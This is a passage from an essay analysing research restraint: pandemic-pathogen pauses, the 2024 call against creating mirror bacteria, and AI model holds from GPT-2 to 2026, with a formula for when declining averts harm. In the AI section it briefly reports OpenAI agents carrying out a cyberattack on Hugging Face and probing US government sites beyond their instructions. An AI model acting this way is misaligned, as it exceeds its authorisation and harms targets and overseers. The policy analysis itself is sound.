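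Under the formula, however, a pause can help even when other countries carry on. Its effect on accident risk depends on whether foreign laboratories do more of these experiments because an American laboratory has stopped, not on whether they could do them or already do similar ones. Complete replacement is unlikely because the work needs high-containment laboratories, trained staff and years of funding. A virologist in Wisconsin who loses a grant is more likely to change topic than to move to another continent, and foreign governments have their own priorities.

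The United States also has influence beyond its own laboratories because it funds research abroad. NIH helped to fund both of the 2011 bird flu studies, including the one in Rotterdam. An American funding rule can therefore stop work in other countries without a treaty, as long as the laboratories want the money. Cutting off their funding completely ends that influence. Under the 2026 policy, the United States no longer makes grants in China, so it can no longer attach safety conditions to research there. The Wuhan case suggests that those conditions were less effective than they might have been, since NIH did not check the work very closely when it could.

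Within the United States, some of the work could move from public to private funding. This might be more dangerous than a move to a well-run laboratory in Europe, because a company with no federal grants has no duty to tell anyone what it is doing.

A national pause protects less against deliberate misuse than against accidents. Accident risks add up across laboratories, so stopping the work at one of them lowers the total, but a method needs to be published only once for an attacker to use it. Anyone with the skill to use the 2012 bird flu papers can still read them, and a later American pause did not change that. A new pause can stop American laboratories from adding to the literature, but a single paper from another country would give an attacker the same information. The journals and the international group of flu researchers who paused in 2012 were better placed than any one government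 to keep methods from being published. The journals waited six months, and the researchers waited a year.

The discussion so far covers only the risk from laboratories. If Salehi and the microbiologists are right that the research helps to prevent natural pandemics, a pause in one country also harms people elsewhere, because vaccines and warnings cross borders. Whether a pause does more good than harm depends on which experiments it stops. A ban limited to making likely pandemic viruses more transmissible would remove most of the danger with fairly little harm to medicine. If Ebright is right about the virology projects that continued, the suspensions of 2025 came close to doing the reverse.

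## The call not to create mirror life

The US funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror bacteria, which do not exist. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some biologists who had hoped to make one came to fear that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and in December 2024 they joined a public call not to make one. They stopped at least a decade before they could have succeeded, whereas the flu researchers of 2012 paused after they had made their viruses.

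### What a mirror organism would be

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this handedness *chirality*. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks, and nobody knows why. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so a mirror organism could only come from a laboratory.

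Handedness matters because biological molecules recognise each other by shape, and a right hand does not fit a left-handed glove. This makes single mirror molecules useful as medicines. A mirror protein can last longer in the body because the enzymes that normally break proteins down cannot bind to it properly. A mirror protein cannot reproduce, but a mirror bacterium could, and the same poor fit might hide it from the immune system.

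Mirror bacteria may escape the immune cells that first detect an invader and take hold of it, because those cells use receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed. If the cells miss the bacteria, later defences such as antibodies may never start properly. According to Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, recalled first thinking "Who cares if it's a mirror?" because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape.

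The viruses and other microbes that kill bacteria in soil and water also depend partly on molecular handedness, so mirror bacteria might spread with few natural enemies. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and said most of them had started out sceptical of the risks.

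### How the biologists changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would resist attack by normal life, but biologists mostly ignored the point because nobody was close to making one. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Northern Virginia for four days to propose daring projects to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. The group hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria as factories for mirror drugs.

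That year the NSF awarded $4 million to researchers who wanted to design and build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

Glass later noticed that the workshop had included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. The alarm came from outside the workshop. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and in 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to work on them. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman took the problem to ecologists and immunologists, who could not find one either.

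By early 2024 a growing group of experts was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had shared the NSF grant and said she was embarrassed not to have raised the danger herself. Glass joined after Relman visited him. He worried that his own work of the past 20 years might help someone build such a cell. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he told Ornes.

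The motives of the scientists who called for mirror life not to be created are easier to trust than those of most people who have declined to build something. Google and Meta held back face search under pressure from critics, regulators and courts, but Adamala faced no lawsuits or protests at her laboratory. Her change of mind also shows how researchers can miss the danger in their own work, since the people best able to build a mirror cell knew little about infection.

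### What the 38 scientists asked for

The paper in *Science* had 38 authors, among them Adamala, Glass, Esvelt, Relman and two Nobel laureates, and came with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They recommended that research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted" and that funders say they will not support it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins for a cell.

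They asked for no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for research or medicine, and they thought most work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness should continue.

Adamala and colleagues take a stricter position on containment than the scientists at Asilomar did in 1975, who accepted Berg's experiment if it used weakened bacteria. They argue that a mirror bacterium designed to die outside the laboratory could still escape through evolution or human error. Other people could also copy the method and leave out the safeguards. Doctors might be able to treat some patients, but nobody could treat forests and wild animals.

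The authors saw little benefit in creating mirror life, because chemists can already make mirror molecules without living cells. Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates, gave another motive for creating it in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025): "it's just that it's a challenge".

Publishing a warning also shows malicious people what to look for, as critics said of the Stanford study on sexual orientation. The risk was smaller for mirror life because nobody would be able to build a mirror bacterium for years, which gave governments time to act on the warning. The scientists also briefed officials at the White House, the United Nations and elsewhere.

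### From a warning to rules

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Conferences followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. Two of the paper's authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

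The same philanthropic money supports much of this activity. Coefficient Giving helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Some of the scientists founded this non-profit, which asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop on the subject. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, reports that public agencies paid for the early science, while philanthropies concerned with human extinction funded the warnings. This makes outside reviews more valuable, though it doesn't make the warnings wrong. According to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety carried out such a review in 2025 and supported the main findings.

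The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not finance research leading to a mirror microorganism, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder, however, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that unless the largest funders make such promises, researchers will find money elsewhere.

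International bodies have so far given advice that does not bind governments or laboratories. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. On 9 March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, which rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It calls for clear red lines and suggests a global forum to set them.

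The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 carries penalties and bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, but it does not mention the parts of a mirror cell. Its definition of a biological agent includes components of microbes, but only those capable of causing harm, so a laboratory making a harmless part for drug research could probably argue that the ban does not apply.

### The doubts about the danger

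David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is weak. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Other sceptics point to glycans, sugars that help the immune system tell the body's own cells from invaders. Glycans exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even on disease-causing microbes, and the body can recognise both.

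Adamala and colleagues cite contrary experiments, in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Both sides are reasoning from single molecules to a whole living bacterium, and neither can check its conclusion directly without building a mirror bacterium.

Perrin also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, since these drugs don't depend on handedness, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of other antibiotics fairly easily. The first computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that new drugs should be possible, but warns that it would be difficult to make and distribute them quickly enough. Perrin's answer also applies only to infected patients, not to crops or wildlife.

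Others doubt that the subject deserves so much attention. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says in Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) that nobody knows whether such organisms could compete or survive outside very controlled conditions. Participants at the National Academies workshop in September 2025 were also divided. The published record, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), includes the point that significant evidence needed to judge the threat is lacking.

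Researchers can get some of that evidence now. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. These experiments wouldn't require anything close to a mirror cell. Reassuring results could begin to meet the condition that the 38 authors set for changing their minds. However, nobody is responsible for deciding when the evidence is compelling enough, a weakness the call shares with the 2015 appeal against editing embryos.

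Doubts about the danger are not a strong reason to build the organism. If Perrin is right, the world would lose only a scientific curiosity and a way of making drugs that it can do without by not making mirror bacteria, but one escape could do irreversible damage if he is wrong. The more practical objection is that a ban on the organism could extend to useful work on molecules.

### Where to stop

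It is not obvious where research towards a mirror bacterium stops being safe. Much of the argument is about the *ribosome*, the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins, perhaps more cheaply than chemists can. It would not be alive, but every mirror cell would need one.

| What a rule could stop | Who wants to stop it | What the rule would cost |
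|---|---|---|
| A living mirror organism | Nearly everyone in the debate | Very little |
| A complete set of mirror genes or proteins for a cell | The 38 authors | Probably little |
| A mirror ribosome | Adamala, among others | A possible cheaper way to make mirror drugs |
| Single mirror molecules | None of the 38 authors | Longer-lasting drugs and research tools |

Adamala thinks that once someone had a mirror ribosome, making a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, replies that a large gap would remain and that the ribosome could produce medically useful proteins. He thinks it is too early to call for a broad moratorium on early research. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept it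 if nobody put it into a cell.

The size of the gap is partly an open technical question. Nobody has yet made a synthetic ribosome of either handedness that works well enough for a cell. Participants at the National Academies workshop asked how steep the "slippery slope" from a mirror ribosome to an organism would be, and some thought natural barriers might limit progress. Despite his doubts about the threat, Ellington suggested at the workshop that the ribosome might be a red line.

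Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors and a co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, argues for stopping well short of the organism. If the line is just before the disaster, he told BBC Science Focus, crossing it even slightly leaves the world at risk. I find no good answer to this in Fady's compromise, which

 depends on everyone who later has a mirror ribosome keeping the same promise. But a line drawn early has to stop work that people want to do. Zhu's laboratory could lose a promising tool, whereas Oehm's company can go on making mirror proteins by chemical means.

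### An agreement nobody has tested

The biologists gave up a goal that very few people could have pursued. Cuéllar and colleagues know of no researchers trying to create mirror bacteria, and think that even a concerted effort to speed up the work might cost $500 million to $1 billion. No company was close to selling a product. The usual argument that a less careful rival will build it first is weak here, because a rival would gain little. Mirror bacteria used as a weapon would threaten even the country that released them.

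Nobody can yet measure whether the call has delayed mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published in November by the research organisation RAND, says scientists might be able to develop it in the next ten to 30 years. The 38 authors gave the same estimate two years earlier, so the range is probably too wide to show a delay. The most direct effect so far is that the NSF project and others like it have shrunk or ended.

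The claim that all such research has stopped also rests on what scientists know of each other's work, which would not include a secret state programme like the Soviet one that began before Asilomar. As with gene-edited babies, a single defector could defeat the norm's purpose, but the harm from mirror life could reach far beyond one family.

The present agreement will become easier to break even if everyone keeps to it for now. Chemists are making larger mirror molecules for medicine, other biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch, and the 38 authors want most of that work to continue. The UN advisers warn that such progress could make mirror life cheaper and put it within reach of more people. A promise not to pursue the organism does not slow this progress. Rules on the ribosome might, but they would be the first to require researchers to give up something they still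 want.

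## Holds on AI models and findings, from GPT-2 to 2026

The biologists who oppose mirror life gave up something nobody could yet build, but AI companies have more often finished a model or a finding before deciding who could have it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, and by 2026 companies were doing it with models that could break into computer networks.

### GPT-2, released in stages

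On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI published a paper on its methods and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

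OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it replaced the hold with a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time while selected outside researchers studied the full model. One group, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions.

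| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The last step made little difference to readers, which OpenAI gave as a reason for taking it. With a single release, OpenAI could not have made that comparison in advance.

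Critics accused OpenAI of hype. According to MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare. The critics had a point, because GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half its attempts were reasonable. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the hold as a precedent for more capable systems. Both sides could be right. GPT-2 was weak enough that the hold protected few people, but this also meant that little was lost by practising on it. However, if a company raises the alarm over a weak model, people may be less likely to listen to its next warning.

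By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Several groups still held back, though no law required it, and a norm of restraint seemed to be forming. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2. Researchers at Etzioni's institute and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of Grover, their own model for writing news stories. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released its model only in a size that was already public elsewhere.

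Later that month, a single group got around OpenAI's hold. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated the full-sized model at Brown University and put their copy online. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate, and they wanted other researchers to be able to build on theirs.

The hold therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. Although the copy was already available, OpenAI waited until November to release the original because it wanted to complete a test case that other developers could learn from.

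When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 further on extremist writing and getting them to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a practical system would need to catch at least 99.9 per cent. The hold may have prevented misuse, but a copy of the model had been public since August, so it is more likely that GPT-2 was less useful to propagandists than OpenAI had feared.

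The episode led to proposals for publication norms. In June 2019 OpenAI began work with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups, on questions that researchers should ask before publishing. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave other developers an account of the staged release and the research partnerships. The Thoughtful Technology Project and the University of Cambridge published a working paper on how to release research on synthetic media. All of this was advice, and anyone can post a model online without going through a journal, where the physicists of 1940 could stop a fission paper.

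### How much time Mythos Preview's hold gained

Clark and Dario Amodei, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software during the delay, whereas OpenAI had used its 2019 delay mainly for study and discussion.

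Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders can't repair a flaw until somebody finds it, so this evidence supports keeping the model from attackers more strongly than it supports the hope that Glasswing would speed up repairs.

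On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Vonk (2026) mentions in the blog post *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the US government pulled Fable 5 that month. If so, the public waited longer than the June date suggests, though Vonk was using Fable 5's successor by September.

OpenAI had clearly caught up by 1 September, when it said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed,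 at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders, and got extra access through a setup error. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded on the hardest network, but it might have matched Mythos Preview on the easier one, so OpenAI may have caught up before September.

The time gained depends on who wanted the ability.

| Who | When they could get something comparable | Time after April |
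|---|---|---|
| The public, behind safeguards | June 2026 | About 2 months |
| A rival laboratory | By September 2026 | At most about 5 months |
| Anyone who downloads a model | Perhaps November 2026, with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Perhaps 7 months |

The last row is the least certain, because no published test compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, directly with Mythos Preview.

When OpenAI caught up, it initially limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. As with GPT-2, a competitor copied a hold it could have undercut. Conscience was probably not the only reason, since Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to assure governments that their models were not too dangerous.

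It is harder to tell how well defenders used the time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in late August Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months left to prepare for attacks using AI. The companies named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. A software company's early access benefits a hospital only after the company has written a fix and the hospital has installed it. By December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was calling on all organisations to respond, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

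### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company can limit who uses a model only while it controls the computers that run it. Once people can download the model's weights, or parameters, they can remove the safeguards and run it themselves. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

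Of the AI holds of 2026, this hold comes closest to declining to build, because users cannot unlock a skill that a model never learned. Mythos Preview, by contrast, has the dangerous ability, and for as long as the model exists Anthropic has to guard that ability against thieves and against users who try to talk the model into using it.

However, Moonshot gave up only a small part of the capability. The score rose by 48 points over the predecessor's, compared with the 57.5 points it would have risen with the material, so the company gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The model now fails 19 per cent of the test instead of 9.5 per cent, which is a real handicap, but an attacker can often try again.

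The loss was probably small because much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that reads code well and notices mistakes can use the same skills to look for weaknesses, and Moonshot could not have removed those skills without ruining the product. Leaving out data should work better for dangerous knowledge that has little to do with anything else the model needs to learn.

The 90.5 per cent score presumably comes from a version trained with the material. If so, Moonshot built the stronger model and withheld it, so "abstention" describes the published model better than it describes the company. Someone with the weights and the right data could also train the missing skills back in, though that takes more work than switching off a safeguard.

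Moonshot seems to have lost little by its restraint. Sebastian Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the downloadable models on a general index a month after its weights came out. Other companies could therefore copy the method without expecting to lose many customers. The delay will end when someone publishes an equally capable model trained on the missing material, and nothing prevents a competitor from doing so.

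### Two discoveries in cryptography

Anthropic had published code-breaking results before it withheld any. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full version. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them gave attackers nothing they could use immediately. But it let other laboratories see that language models could do this kind of research.

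On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

Withholding the details made the danger hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's lattice results of 30 November described a theoretical attack that independent cryptographers called impractical. Two days later the NSA called for faster upgrades because of other findings, which it did not describe. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was, and that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. The first public check came from Britain's NCSC, which had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief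 technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

A third company could also make such a discovery, but a single repeat is weak evidence of how soon that might happen. If the second discovery came three months after the first, and discoveries arrive at random at a steady average rate, a 90 per cent confidence interval for the average wait between them runs from about one month to nearly five years.

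The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful. Both discoveries came from tests of unreleased models, so the most likely explanation is that both companies' models had become good enough at mathematics at around the same time. A third laboratory will probably find similar weaknesses when its own models reach that level. If it is six months behind, the secret may last about six months, regardless of the gap between the first two discoveries. Google, which had also made faster progress than it expected, may be much less than six months behind.

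Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, there are probably few such weaknesses to find. If each found different ones, there are probably many more, and an attacker who never learns the withheld methods may find another way in.

The hold must last until defenders have replaced the vulnerable cryptography. For the two companies' own systems, that means up to about seven months. Britain's timetable, which the NCSC has not changed, gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has the newer protection, according to Whitehouse, but it would be unwise to count on four years of secrecy while the rest is upgraded. Anyone who has recorded old encrypted messages can also keep them until a way to decrypt them appears.

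Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". If that is right, the weakness threatens governments more than people with bank accounts. A foreign intelligence service with good mathematicians and a strong AI model is among the most likely to find the weakness independently, so the hold gives the least protection against the attackers best able to use it.

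Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned the pause in cryptography research that Reuters reported. In their statement, they defended testing models for these abilities before release, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards cover the models their own staff use as well as the commercial ones, so they also limit some of the companies' future work.

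### Promises to pause

The large laboratories have also published safety frameworks that set out in advance when they would hold back. A framework defines dangerous levels of capability, requires tests for them, and commits the company to safeguards before it goes further. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, a model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. Astra's critical rating in September 2026 therefore affected how OpenAI could develop the model, as well as who could use it.

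The 2025 revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

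Such clauses rest on the argument from replaceability, which is strongest when a dangerous system is already on sale. But every company that reasons this way ties its standards to those of its least careful competitor. The company also decides for itself whether the condition holds, when it is losing customers and has a strong incentive to conclude that it does.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, first in July, after its AI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face. It paused again on 26 September, after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition,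 and it released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, about seven weeks later. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, but they are little evidence that it would stop for a year.

Two weeks before the second pause, Amodei had published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026), which presents the essay in French, Puel asks whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. The question is fair because Anthropic had removed its own promise to halt seven months earlier. According to Vonk, the essay committed Anthropic only to the first of its three steps, having outside evaluators work inside the company, and the other two were requests to everyone else. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam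 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a voluntary slowdown. The heads of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind also responded favourably that day.

### The antitrust suit

Six days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made such an agreement when their leaders endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down alone.

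The case will probably depend on whether the leaders' public replies amounted to an agreement. Courts can infer one without a signed document, but a post in support of an essay does not commit anybody to a date or a speed. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they got less for their money, which may be difficult because three of the four companies released stronger models in the autumn.

Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI is too dangerous for profit-seeking companies to control through private agreements. This is a serious objection because companies that agree to slow down can protect the public, but they can also protect their own lead and save money, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which they were doing.

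Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his suggestion that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

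President Trump showed no interest in a slowdown, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

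The NSA's request to pause code-breaking research may carry less legal risk than a pact between companies, because each company could agree with the agency without promising anything to a competitor. No agency has made a similar request for a general slowdown. In July, senior staff at several laboratories had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the plaintiffs win, a company that would hold back only if its rivals did could still watch what they do, but could not safely agree with them to stop.

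## Whether declining changes the outcome when competitors exist

A company that cannot safely agree with its rivals to stop can still refuse on its own. The effect depends on how likely a rival is to do the same work, how much later it would do it, and how much more harm its version would cause. A short calculation combines these factors, and the eight cases suggest rough values for it.

### The value of a delay

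Suppose a capability would do harm *h* a year for *T* years if the researcher built it now, a total of *hT*. If the researcher declines, a rival builds it with probability *q* after a delay of *D* years. The harm then lasts only *T* − *D* years, so declining averts *hD*. With probability 1 − *q* nobody builds it, and declining averts the whole of *hT*. On average, declining averts

*h*[(1 − *q*)*T* + *qD*]

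If a capability would do harm for ten years, and there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would build it after a two-year delay, declining to build it averts an expected 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 years of harm. More than a third of that comes from the 10 per cent chance that no rival ever builds it, so it matters whether "someone else will build it" means a 90 per cent chance or certainty.

The rival may also be less careful. If its version does *m* times as much harm each year, declining averts

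*h*[*T* − *qm*(*T* − *D*)]

If the rival's version is 40 per cent more harmful, the expected harm after a refusal is 0.9 × 1.4 × 8 = 10.08 years' worth. Building would have caused 10 years' worth, so refusing no longer reduces the expected harm.

| Assumptions | Years of harm averted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 10, *q* = 0.9, *D* = 2 | 2.8 | 28% |
| The rival is certain to build it (*q* = 1) | 2.0 | 20% |
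| The rival is only a year behind (*D* = 1) | 1.9 | 19% |
| The rival's version is 40% more harmful (*m* = 1.4) | −0.1 | −1% |
| The harm would end after three years anyway (*T* = 3) | 2.1 | 70% |

Some people at AI companies say they must build a capability because their competitors are less responsible. With these numbers, that argument holds only if the competitor would be at least about 39 per cent more harmful (*m* of about 1.39). Nobody has measured *m* in any of the eight cases. It was probably above 1 when Clearview gave police an untested app, but there is no good basis for estimating it for the companies that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon.

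The last row of the table is most useful for flaws that people can repair. A two-year delay prevents most of a harm that ends once defenders replace the broken part, but little of a harm that lasts for decades. A few months of secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses therefore helps Anthropic and OpenAI, which are upgrading quickly, much more than it helps an organisation that upgrades in 2030.

### One willing actor among many

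The delay formula lumps all the rivals together in *q*, which rises quickly with their number. If each of *n* actors independently goes ahead with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five actors each independently have a 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. With twenty actors, it is 88 per cent.

A harmful project can go ahead even when no actor is reckless or greedy. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of a project, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic member therefore decides what happens, even if the average estimate is quite accurate, a problem known as the *unilateralist’s curse*.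 Suppose the project’s true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. Each member then has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good idea, and with four members the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent.

One group can undo the restraint of others, as when a well-meaning group put a copy of GPT-2 online while others held back. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism probably only four governments knew until the late 1970s. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues' example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is weaker. They credit him with single-handedly triggering Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues after war broke out in 1939, but George Thomson had already decided that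 spring to warn the British government.

One remedy is for each actor to require more than a barely positive estimate of a project's value before going ahead. If projects are equally likely to be good or bad, and the errors in the estimates vary as much as the projects' true values, two actors do best when each requires an estimate more than about half a standard deviation above zero. For four actors, the threshold is a full standard deviation. Actors can also let the group decide, as Bostrom and colleagues say biologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research in 1974.

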